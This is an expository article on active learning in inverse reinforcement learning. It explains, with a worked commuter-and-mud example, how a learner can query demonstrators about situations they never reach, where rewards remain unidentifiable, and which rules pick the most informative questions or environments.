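# Asking demonstrators about situations they never reach: active queries in inverse reinforcement learning

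## What demonstrations leave out and what a learner can ask

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goals of a person or program from its behaviour. A system called the learner observes a demonstrator doing a task and looks for a reward that the demonstrator could be trying to maximise. A reward is a function that scores situations and actions. Researchers use this method when they cannot write the reward by hand, typically in driving and robotics. They often prefer learning a reward to copying the behaviour because a reward can still guide a machine after circumstances change.

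A competent demonstrator stays out of trouble, so a good driver's ordinary trips don't show what that driver would do in a skid. Some learners therefore pick a situation and ask the demonstrator about it. This request is called a query, and the answer might be an action, a whole demonstration or a judgement.

### The decision process and its inverse

A commuter drives from home to work every morning. At any moment she is in some state, which might specify the junction she is at and whether the level crossing ahead is open, and she can take one of several actions, such as a turn. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given her current state and action. These states, actions and probabilities form a Markov decision process (MDP) when combined with a reward for every state and action and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov"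 refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities don't depend on how she reached her current state. Her policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) that she takes action a in state s, for every state, including the ones she never sees.

Suppose she loses one point of reward for each minute on the road, and γ is 1 because the trip is short. Three roads leave the first junction. The ring road takes 20 minutes. The town road also takes 20, but a shut crossing adds ten on one morning in five, so it averages 22. The hill road takes 30. The function Q*(s,a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then makes the best choice at every later state. At the first junction, it is therefore −20 for the ring road, −22 for the town road and −30 for the hill road.

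Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the reverse problem of recovering the reward from optimal behaviour and the rest of the MDP. Two of their three algorithms start from the demonstrator's entire policy. The third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which they regard as the more realistic case. States can be missing in this third case, because the commuter's entire policy includes her action on the hill road but a finite set of her trips probably doesn't.

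Many rewards can explain a policy, even when the entire policy is known. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. No query about actions in the same MDP can remove this ambiguity. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) distinguish it from the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the policy in certain states, which a learner can remove by asking about those states.

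Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and most of the work on queries allows for them with one formula:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the probabilities at each state scaled to add up to one. A demonstrator who follows the formula is Boltzmann-rational: better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the best one. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows without bound the behaviour becomes optimal (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). With β = 1, the commuter takes the ring road on 88% of mornings and the town road on 12%. She takes the hill road about once in 25,000 mornings, or once in a century at 250 working days a year.

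Her lapses are useful because her occasional trips on the town road show how much better the ring road is, whereas a perfectly optimal commuter would show only that it is best. As Lopes and colleagues point out, a demonstrator who sometimes chooses second-best actions gives the learner a ranking of actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier theory's assumption of perfect demonstrators is unrealistic and also makes the reward harder to identify.

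### Three ways for a state to go missing

The demonstrations don't include the hill road because the commuter avoids it. Her avoidance is evidence about the road, since Q* at the first junction depends on what lies along every road out of it. But it is weak evidence of how much worse the hill road is. If the hill road took 40 minutes instead of 30, she would take it about once in 550 million mornings instead of once in 25,000. A year without a hill trip has a probability of 99% at 30 minutes and practically 100% at 40, so the learner can't tell the two apart. It also can't tell whether she dislikes the gradient or merely the length, or what she would do if she met ice there. Bajgar and colleagues point out that many of the risky situations in which one would most want a machine to behave reliably may be rare in demonstrations.

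A learner may accidentally reach states that a demonstrator avoids. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how this affects a program that simply copies the demonstrator. Suppose the program errs with probability ε at each state of the kind the demonstrator visits. One error can put it in a state unlike any in its data, where it has no basis for acting well, so it can go on to make more errors. Over T steps it can make as many as T²ε mistakes. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

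Demonstrations also miss some states because of how other people behave. On the commuter's ring road there is a single-lane bridge, and oncoming drivers always wait for her to cross, so she has never met one halfway. Her own choices can't produce that encounter. It requires a deviation, which is when another agent departs from the expected course of play. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself. Some drivers obey, and others leave the recommended route if it suits them. The paper constructs a small game in which one state never occurs while everybody obeys but always occurs once a particular agent disobeys. A learner can match the demonstrator exactly at every state that obedient play visits and still give bad advice in that one. Even infinitely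 many demonstrations of obedient play wouldn't show what the demonstrator would have recommended after the deviation.

Demonstrations also leave out unreachable states. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a state as unreachable at a given time step if no policy visits it at that step with positive probability. The office car park is unreachable one minute after the commuter leaves home, however she drives. If it never freezes where she lives, an icy ring road is unreachable at every step. No number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can determine the reward in such a state, because changing that reward does not affect what the demonstrator does. Villin and colleagues fix the demonstrator's behaviour there by convention, for instance as a uniform choice among the actions, since no trajectory or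 value depends on it. The mathematics therefore leaves open what the commuter would do on ice, though she might have a firm view.

The remedy is to change the environment she drives in. In Villin and colleagues' setting, the learner chooses the dynamics (the starting conditions and the transition function), and the demonstrator then performs the task under them. They mention a driving simulator that can vary the road conditions and a robotics laboratory that can vary the placement, mass or friction of objects. Such changes cost little compared with a skilled operator's time.

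These boundaries depend on the choice of model. An MDP has a single decision-maker, so everyone else is part of the transition function. If oncoming drivers never enter the bridge ahead of the commuter, the transition function gives that event zero probability, and the encounter counts as unreachable, like the ice. But the drivers could enter. They have their own goals and may hold back because of what they expect her to do. Representing this requires a Markov game, in which several agents choose actions and the next state depends on all their actions. In what follows, an unvisited state is one that somebody could reach but that the demonstrator's own policy never, or almost never, leads to. This definition includes the hill road and the encounter on the bridge but excludes the ice.

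### Forms of query

The forms of query differ in how close they bring the person to the state in question. The closest is a full demonstration, in which the person acts from a starting state the learner has chosen, either real or simulated. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this suits driving, where actions follow each other so quickly that people will find a session in a simulator more natural than labelling many separate moments. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) did this with a physical robot, Simon, which 18 participants taught to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Simon moved its hand to a pose high above the salad bowl, where people were unlikely to begin on their own, and asked how to add salt from there. The participant then guided the arm by hand through the motion. However, the learner controls only the start. The demonstrator follows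 their own policy after that, so a commuter placed on the hill road may take the first turning back to the ring.

A learner can ask for corrections to its own mistakes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the demonstrator for the right action in each. It adds these pairs to the earlier data, retrains on all of it and repeats. In their tests, a human expert supplied the actions for a kart-racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied those for Super Mario Bros. For a person, giving these corrections is halfway between demonstrating and answering questions about hypothetical situations, because the state really occurs but the person didn't get into it. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the person's action also has no effect on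 what happens next, so the kart continues off the track while the expert steers correctly. The corrections still cover the states that matter to the learner, because its own mistakes lead to them.

A learner asks for less when it requests an action label, which is the action the demonstrator would take in a given state. Lopes and colleagues based the first active algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning on this request, choosing the state where the learner was least sure of the demonstrator's policy. They tested it in simulation with an artificial demonstrator, a program that computes the same action whether the state is real or described. A person given a description or a picture has to imagine being in that state. For some tasks the request hardly makes sense, and Cakmak and Thomaz give the example of asking somebody for the motor commands that suit a given configuration of a robot's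 arm.

When a learner asks for a judgement, the person doesn't have to act. Simon also performed motions and asked whether it could pour cereal that way. Participants took about 3 seconds to answer such a question and 24 to give a demonstration. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method in which the learner doesn't have to perform the motions either. ReQueST learns a model of how the world moves, uses it to generate trajectories, and asks the user to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Because the user only views these situations, the method can learn that crashing is bad without anyone having to crash a car.

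Their example of a question worth inventing is the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train continue towards several people or divert it towards fewer. A learner may need to find out whether a user judges by consequences alone or believes that one may not actively harm a person. In ordinary states, one of the tracks is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people, and both kinds of user give the same labels. Their labels differ only in the rare state where there are people on both tracks and more of them on the train's current track. ReQueST searches for such informative cases, and a parameter sets how heavily the search penalises unlikely trajectories. If the parameter is zero, the invented scenes can become incomprehensible to the user, but if it is large, they become too ordinary to be informative.

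The remaining form of query, the strategy method, comes from experimental economics. A player in a game states a reply to every move that another player might make, before learning which one was made, and the experimenter then carries out the reply to the actual move. Under the direct-response method, the player sees the actual move before replying. On the bridge, the strategy method would have the commuter write down each morning what she will do if the oncoming driver waits and if the driver comes on. She imagines both situations, as with an action label, but one of her answers will be carried out. This query also most directly addresses the gap that Tang and colleagues identify, since it elicits a contingent response (what the demonstrator would do if a given unvisited state came about) for each possible deviation.

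### What an answer may report

A commuter who is asked which road she takes to work will say the ring road every time, even though she takes the town road on 12% of mornings. She answers with the road she thinks she should take, which in the model is the action with the highest Q*, but her choice when she drives is a draw from π. If she has β = 1 and the roads differ by two minutes, the probability that she takes the ring road on all of a hundred mornings is about three in a million. A learner that treats a hundred identical answers as a hundred observed mornings will therefore conclude that she minds the town road much more than she does, or that she hardly ever lapses.

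Judgements can also differ from conduct because people may approve of things that they would not do themselves. Simon showed participants one valid way to pour cereal that was far from every demonstration they gave, which Cakmak and Thomaz attribute to the difficulty of moving the robot's joints around that region. A person who answers "yes" to that motion accepts it but does not indicate whether they would ever choose it. Such answers help in teaching a robot to pour, because it learns more ways to do the job, but they can mislead a learner that is trying to predict the person. Reddy and colleagues introduce the trolley problem by asking what the reader would do, but their method collects judgements of somebody else's behaviour. People may differ in how closely those judgements match what they would do themselves.

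A person may also answer with what she wants others to expect. Suppose the commuter says she would never back off the bridge for an oncoming driver. She could be predicting her own behaviour, or she could be warning other drivers. A warning works only while they believe it, and while they believe it they wait, so her daily driving never tests it. If a driver didn't wait, she might reverse at once. Or she might refuse, even to her own disadvantage, because being known for refusing keeps the bridge clear. Her refusal would then be a contingent commitment, a response she holds to because expecting it changes what others do. This ambiguity hardly arises with the hill road, where nobody else's behaviour depends on her answer, but it does arise once somebody else can hear the answer and act on it.

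Two questions about such answers can therefore be tested with evidence. The first is how far an answer narrows down the person's reward, and whether it shows how the person would respond to somebody else's deviation. The second is whether the answer is faithful, meaning it matches what the person would do if actually placed in the state. Theorems and simulations with artificial demonstrators help with the first question, but they generally assume faithfulness. Testing that assumption requires people, in situations where what they said can be compared with what they then did.

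## How much an answer at an unvisited state says about the reward

### A question about mud

Suppose part of the commuter's hill road turns to mud. She takes the ring road as usual and never reaches the mud, so the learner queries her about what she would do there. The unknown is m, the points she gains or loses by being in the mud. The learner gives equal probability to m = −1, which is as bad for her as one extra minute of driving, and m = −8, which is as bad as eight.

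Just before the mud, she can either cross or take a detour that is four minutes longer. Crossing yields 10 + m and the detour yields 6. The learner knows these figures and knows that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With only two actions, the Boltzmann formula becomes:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − (10 + m)))

If she hardly minds mud (m = −1), crossing is worth 9 and she crosses with probability 0.953. If she hates it (m = −8), crossing is worth 2 and the probability is 0.018. The answer "cross" is therefore 53 times as likely if m = −1 as if m = −8. If the learner starts with even odds, "cross" moves them to 53 to 1 in favour of m = −1, and "detour" moves them to 21 to 1 in favour of m = −8.

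Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty from an answer. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The answer "cross" would leave 0.13 bits, and "detour" would leave 0.27. The two answers are about equally likely under the learner's prior, so on average 0.20 bits remain and the expected gain is about 0.80 bits.

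The learner gains far less information from watching her usual route than from one answer. If she never errs, she takes the ring road whatever m is, and the gain is zero. If she lapses as often as β = 1 implies, she very occasionally takes the hill road, and slightly more often if she doesn't mind mud. With the travel times given earlier, the expected gain from a year of watching is less than 0.002 bits, so it would take more than 400 years of watching to match the expected gain from one answer.

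However, not every unvisited state is informative. If the detour took 20 minutes longer instead of four, she would almost certainly cross at either value of m, and the learner would learn almost nothing about m from her answer. Learners use acquisition functions, which score possible queries, to avoid such questions.

Even a good question gives only a rough estimate of m. Suppose m could be anything from 0 to −8 and the commuter never errs. Her answer then shows only whether m is above or below −4, because the detour adds four minutes to her trip. If the learner could change the length of the detour, it could halve the range with each answer and narrow it to one point after three answers. But the length depends on the roads, which a learner that can only ask questions cannot change.

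### What perfect answers leave open

The learner could infer so much from one answer because it already knew every other part of the reward. Usually it also has to learn what other places are worth. Suppose drivers collect points on reaching each place, and a driver in the mud can only go on to a lane that nobody can reach any other way. Ana gets −8 in the mud and 10 on the lane, Bea gets −1 and 3, and they score everything else alike. Crossing is worth 2 to both of them and the detour is worth 6, so they behave identically everywhere. No question about what they would do on these roads can reveal that they value the mud and the lane differently.

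This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole journey, what is added when the driver enters a state cancels what is subtracted when she leaves it, so only the −Φ(s) at the start remains (if γ is 1, Φ also has to be zero at the destination). The value of every action in state s therefore changes by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. The Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, since they depend only on the differences between the actions' values. Bea's reward is Ana's reward shaped with γ = 1, Φ = 7 in the mud and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

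Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a theorem from earlier work that measures this ambiguity. It concerns demonstrators who get a bonus for varying their actions, which leads them to choose by a close relative of the Boltzmann formula. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any assignment of a value v(s) to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and gives the states those values:

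r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. In a task with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. Knowing the full policy determines 300 of them and leaves one free for each state. Any two rewards that share a policy differ only through v, and this difference is exactly potential shaping. So even a learner that knows every choice probability at every state can determine the reward only up to potential shaping. Demonstrators who never err leave even more undetermined, because their answers show which action is best but not by how much.

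The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner only has to predict what Ana and Bea do on these roads. But if the council lays a gravel path round the mud and onto the lane, Ana will take the path, which is worth 10 to her, over the detour, which is worth 6. Bea will keep to the detour because the path is worth only 3 to her. A learner that has confused the two will advise one of them badly, but it can tell them apart by watching them for a morning after the path opens.

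### Changing the roads

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much a learner can infer about the reward if it can change the environment and observe the resulting behaviour. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability is between rewards that explain the behaviour in every environment tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. The confusion between Ana and Bea is of this kind. Representational unidentifiability is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, so adding a constant to every state's reward or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this kind of ambiguity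 as superficial because it amounts to a choice of units.

They then show that a learner with complete control over the transition function can remove all the experimental ambiguity, to any desired accuracy. Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by knockout tournament. To find the best, it pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the demonstrator, at either state of a pair, can stay there forever or move to the other. The state the demonstrator prefers goes on to the next round. A similar tournament finds the worst state. The algorithm then lets the demonstrator stay in an intermediate state or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The learner adjusts α until the demonstrator is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

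The learner runs these searches for all the states at once. Amin and Singh give the number of environments it needs as O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 26 environments are enough.

In each environment, the learner sees the demonstrator's action at every state, so a person who had to answer state by state would face about 8,000 questions. The method also assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. A binary search doesn't return to the half it has discarded, so one wrong answer early on can spoil the result for that state.

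A learner can get a similar result by changing the incentives instead of the roads. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into an unknown part, which is the same in all of a person's tasks, and a known part specific to each task. If the learner sets the known part, it can offer the commuter a bonus for crossing the mud and adjust it until she is indifferent. If she switches at a bonus of 4, then m must be −8, since 10 − 8 + 4 = 6. The learner can again search all the states at once, so it needs O(log(1/ε)) tasks, however many states there are.

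Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy falls short of the person's own by more than ε. The learner keeps a region of rewards that are still possible and acts on the reward at the centre. Each demonstration cuts away about half of the region. If the reward consists of d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes. This worst-case bound is loose. For ten unknown numbers and ε = 0.1, the bound in the proof comes to about 1,065 mistakes. The learner may also never identify the reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration teaches it all it needs, and it learns nothing about what the person would want elsewhere.

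In this second setting, the learner may make a mistake partway through a task. If the person's demonstration then begins at the usual starting point, the person may never reach the state where the learner went wrong, and the demonstration may be irrelevant. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person start from that state. DAgger collects its corrections in such states for the same reason.

Sometimes the learner can't change the environment or the incentives, but has data from two different environments. Data from one environment leaves one unknown per state, but the same reward has to explain the behaviour in both. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these equations determine all but one of the unknowns. The test uses only the transition functions and discount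 factors, so a learner that knows these can run it before collecting any demonstrations. It requires both demonstrators to have the same reward, which is a strong assumption if they are different people.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including the demonstrators' actions. The commuter may hate rain, but she can't cause or stop it, so her choices don't show how much she would give up for a dry day. This matters only if someone later uses the learned reward to guide a machine that can affect the weather.

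### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Learners usually can't design their own environments. They must choose from a fixed set and can get only a few demonstrations. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: choose the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards, even if the demonstrator's behaviour is as uninformative as possible. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

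Amin and Singh tested an approximate version in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. The learner could put up walls and then see the artificial demonstrator's whole policy. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. With only one maze, the error was more than 5, even when they picked the best maze and settings with hindsight. Most of the improvement came from using several mazes, and choosing them with the greedy rule instead of a random one reduced the remaining error by about 70%.

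Villin and colleagues assume that the learner sees individual journeys by a noisy demonstrator, rather than the whole policy of a perfect one. To choose the next environment, the learner measures how strongly behaviour in each environment depends on each part of the reward. The measure is the curvature of the demonstrator's optimal value, which is how quickly the slope of that value changes as the reward changes.

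In the mud example with β = 1, the curvature with respect to m is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the commuter crosses. It peaks at 0.25 when m = −4, because she is indifferent there and a small change in m changes her behaviour the most. It falls to 0.045 at m = −1 and 0.018 at m = −8. The curvature is zero on a route that cannot lead to the mud, so observing more journeys there gives no information about m.

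When several parts of the reward are unknown, they can change in different combinations, called directions, and the curvature can differ between directions. On the original roads, raising the reward for the mud and lowering the reward for the lane by the same amount doesn't affect behaviour, so the curvature is zero in that direction, which is the one that separates Ana from Bea. It becomes positive once the gravel path opens. Potential shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states always lie in directions of zero curvature.

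The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through all the environments in turn and watches the demonstrator in each. It can't choose well yet, because the curvature depends on the reward it is trying to learn.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the reward from all the journeys so far and uses that estimate to calculate the curvatures. For each environment, it compares the curvature in every direction with the total from past demonstrations. It then picks the environment where this ratio is largest in some direction, watches the demonstrator there and updates its estimate.

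The same ratio also limits how badly the learned reward can perform in that environment, so the learner asks for its next demonstration in the environment where its current reward might perform worst.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks as Õ(1/n), which is inverse proportion to the number of rounds n, apart from logarithmic factors. Errors in the reward shrink only like 1/√n, but the loss depends on the square of the error. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, whereas their guarantee for taking turns among the environments gets worse with every redundant one. An environment outside the set may have a further loss that no number of demonstrations removes, because behaviour there can depend on directions in the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If nobody sees Ana and Bea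 on roads like those with the gravel path, the learner can't predict which of them will use it.

Simulations by Villin and colleagues show when choosing environments is worthwhile. In one test, the learner had ten randomly generated environments and 100 journeys, and they then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. When the ten differed from each other by similar amounts, the loss (in hundredths) was 2.93 for the two-phase method, 3.15 for taking turns and 18.18 for staying in a single environment, so using a variety of environments mattered much more than choosing among them. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the losses were 13.63, 19.59 and 24.36, so choosing well mattered more.

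In a second test, with 100 mazes, active selection did as well after 20 journeys as taking turns did after 100 journeys. But the theorem doesn't cover this variant, which had no warm-up. The variant with a warm-up took about 60 journeys to catch up with it. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. Such a maze resembles a query at an unvisited state because it puts the demonstrator in a situation that ordinary demonstrations would leave out.

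All the demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the assumed formula exactly. The tests also used small environments with known dynamics.

### When the answers are wrong

So far, the commuter's answers have had the same probabilities as her actions at the mud. The table shows how much the learner can expect to gain from one answer when those probabilities differ. In each row, the learner knows how she answers.

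| How she answers | Chance of "cross" if m = −1 | Chance of "cross" if m = −8 | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfully | 0.953 | 0.018 | 0.80 |
| With 20% of answers flipped at random | 0.772 | 0.211 | 0.24 |
| Always the opposite of what she would do | 0.047 | 0.982 | 0.80 |
| Always "cross" if m = −8, otherwise faithfully | 0.953 | 1 | 0.02 |

Random errors make answers weaker evidence. If, for illustration, 20% of them are flipped, "cross" moves the odds by only 3.7 to 1 instead of 53 to 1. Three such answers in a row bring the odds to about 49 to 1, so the learner can make up for the errors by asking more often, provided the errors are independent. They may not be if the same person answers the same question three times.

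The flips also distort the estimate if the learner doesn't know about them, because random errors make the demonstrator seem closer to indifferent than they are. If the learner asks many times and picks the value of m that best fits the share of "cross" answers, it will settle on −2.8 when the true value is −1, and on −5.3 when the true value is −8.

Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose m = −8, but the commuter always says "cross", perhaps because she underestimates how much the mud will bother her. Each time she answers, a learner that trusts her multiplies its odds in favour of m = −1 by 53. After two answers, it assigns the wrong value a probability of more than 99.9%. Further questions raise that probability, and the answers give little sign of the error, because a person with m = −1 would also say "cross" 95% of the time. If the learner then drives for her, it will take her through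 the mud for 2 points when the detour would have given her 6.

Knowing about the error hardly helps in this case (last row of the table), because both kinds of person now give nearly the same answer. By contrast, if the learner knows that a person always says the opposite of the truth, it can learn as much from that person as from a truthful one. How much an answer reveals about the reward depends on whether people with different rewards still answer differently and whether the learner models those answers correctly.

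No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Joar Skalse asks in his essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* whether errors in the learned reward stay in proportion to errors in the model. If they do, inverse reinforcement learning may be a workable way to learn what people want. If slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on it. One of his examples of a model error is assuming that people discount the future at a constant rate when their discount rate changes with the delay.

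In the mud example, the answer to Skalse's question depends on where the learner asks. Suppose m = −8 and the commuter says "cross" five percentage points more often than she would actually cross. With the four-minute detour, the learner's estimate moves from −8 to −6.6. With an eight-minute detour she is indifferent, and the same error moves the estimate only to −7.8. Questions about close decisions are therefore more robust to small errors of this kind. This follows from curvature, because a small error in behaviour corresponds to a small error in the reward where behaviour responds strongly to it. Asking about close decisions does not help if the person always says "cross", because the estimate of m rises without limit as the answers accumulate.

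Villin and colleagues prove a more general result for small errors, assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally for a reward close to the true one. This assumption covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the task, or slightly more or less consistent than the learner assumes. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs. Its loss includes an extra term proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, and more demonstrations do not remove this term.

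However, the theorem's definition of "close" is very strict. The permitted difference shrinks as the task gets longer and the demonstrator more consistent. It is about five millionths under the settings of the paper's simulations, where the whole reward has a size of at most 1. The method may well tolerate larger errors than the proof allows, but the guarantee doesn't cover a commuter who answers as if m were −1 when it is −8.

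The learner could discover her mistake by placing her at the mud and watching, since she would take the detour 98% of the time. But if it gives equal weight to what she does and what she says, one observed detour won't outweigh her answer. Her "cross" moved the odds by 53 to 1 and the detour moves them back by 21 to 1, leaving them at about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong value. To do better, the learner needs to know how often people's answers about states they don't reach differ from what they do there.

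## Simulated tests of where to ask

A learner that can ask about any state needs a way to choose which one. Lopes and colleagues set out a procedure for this in 2009, and most later methods change only the rule that picks the state. Researchers usually test these rules in gridworlds, which are maps of squares that each have a reward, where an artificial demonstrator moves one square at a time.

### The query loop

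The learner repeats four steps:

1. It works out how probable each possible reward is, given the answers so far. These probabilities form the posterior. By Bayes' rule, each is proportional to the reward's prior probability multiplied by the probability of all the observed actions under that reward.
2. It draws a sample of rewards from the posterior, often several hundred, and calculates the policy that a demonstrator with each of those rewards would follow.
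3. It uses the sample to score every state with an acquisition function.
4. It asks for an action or a demonstration at the state with the best score, adds the answer to its data and returns to the first step.

The learner can score a state that nobody has visited because every candidate reward implies a policy for the whole map. The commuter has never been to the mud, but m = −1 and m = −8 predict different actions there, so the learner can tell that the mud is worth asking about.

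In the tests of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sampling took between five seconds and five minutes per question on maps of 36 to 100 squares, while scoring the states took almost no time. On the larger maps, a person answering the questions would spend most of the session waiting.

### Asking where the action is uncertain

Lopes and colleagues send the learner to the state where it is least sure of the demonstrator's policy. Each sampled reward gives a value for π(a|s). The learner sorts these values into K equal bins between 0 and 1, and μ(k) is the share that falls in bin k. The score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions:

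H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k)

Here |A| is the number of actions. The score is zero if all the sampled rewards predict the same probabilities, and it rises as their predictions diverge.

In one test, the states were 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, and the demonstrator always walked towards a peak at 0.15. The learner had seen only that the demonstrator walks inwards from both ends. It asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak much as a binary search would.

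Choosing the questions helped in one of two larger tests. When the only unknown was the position of a goal among 225 squares, the learner needed about a third as many answers to match the accuracy of random questioning. When each of 100 squares had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions brought no apparent advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that an answer at one square then gives too little information about the others. Active learning therefore depends on prior knowledge that links the rewards of different states, such as the knowledge that all mud is equally unpleasant.

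The score can also be high at a junction where the answer wouldn't change the learner's route. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the main road saving the commuter one minute over the lane and to it saving three. With β = 1, she takes the main road 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. With ten bins, these values fall in different bins, so the junction scores a full bit. But if the learner's only goal is to drive well, asking there doesn't help, because the main road is better in both cases.

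*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* illustrates this fault with an action that earns 5 or 7 points when the alternative earns 1, and β = 2. With these numbers, however, the rule as Lopes and colleagues defined it would give a score of zero, because the two probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.99999, would fall in the same bin if there were ten bins. The fault appears only when the probabilities are further apart, as they are for the commuter.

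Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by asking only which action is best. Each candidate reward h gives a vote h(s,a) of +1 to every action that it makes optimal in state s and −1 to the others. The learner weights the votes by the posterior probability p(h) and finds the leading action's total:

W(s) = maxₐ Σₕ p(h) h(s,a)

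The learner asks where W is lowest. W is 1 if all the candidates agree on a best action and 0 if they split evenly between two. At the commuter's junction W is 1, so the learner doesn't ask there. After each answer, the learner reduces the weight of the candidates that disagree with the answer but doesn't discard them, so unlike an ordinary binary search, it can recover from a wrong answer.

Melo and Lopes also prove what they call the first bound on the number of queries in active inverse reinforcement learning. To identify the right candidate with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at most (1/λ) ln(|H|/δ) answers, where |H| is the number of candidates and λ measures how much each answer helps. If there are 500 candidates and two actions, and the demonstrator errs 10% of the time but the learner assumes 20%, the bound for 95% confidence is about 100 answers at best.

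The proof requires the learner to overestimate the error rate. If its estimate is exactly right, λ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also requires a restricted set of candidate policies. If every policy is possible, the learner can't generalise from one state to another and has to ask about every state.

The bound doesn't cover Melo and Lopes's simulations, because the learner knew the exact error rate, but it still learned quickly. It started with 500 candidate rewards, which always included the true one. It needed about ten answers to identify the true reward in a driving game with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze of 900 squares. Melo and Lopes compared their rule with two other active rules. One used the entropy of the candidates' votes, and the other, which was far slower to compute, estimated the value of each possible answer. All three performed similarly on small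 problems, but the entropy rule fell behind as the number of actions grew. Any sensible rule seems to have been good enough when the candidate set was small and included the true reward.

### Asking where mistakes are expensive

Neither of these scores considers what a mistake would cost. A junction where the wrong turn adds a minute can score as highly as one where it adds an hour. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each state by how badly the learner might do from there:

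score(s) = the α-quantile of V*(s) − V^π(s)

V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the best policy, and V^π(s) is the same total under the learner's current policy. The difference varies across the sampled rewards. If α is 0.95 and the score is 10, there is a 95% probability, given the sampled rewards, that the learner's policy would earn at most 10 points less than the best policy when starting from s. In finance, this measure is called value at risk. The learner asks about the state with the highest score and stops when every score is below a chosen threshold, so it can stop before its budget of questions runs out.

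In gridworlds of 64 squares, this rule reduced the learner's losses faster than random questions or the rule of Lopes and colleagues. Its advantage over random questions was small in one set of tests, which Brown and colleagues attribute to dense rewards that made nearly any question informative. On a map with sparse rewards, a learner asking random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as one using this rule to make the worst-case loss negligible.

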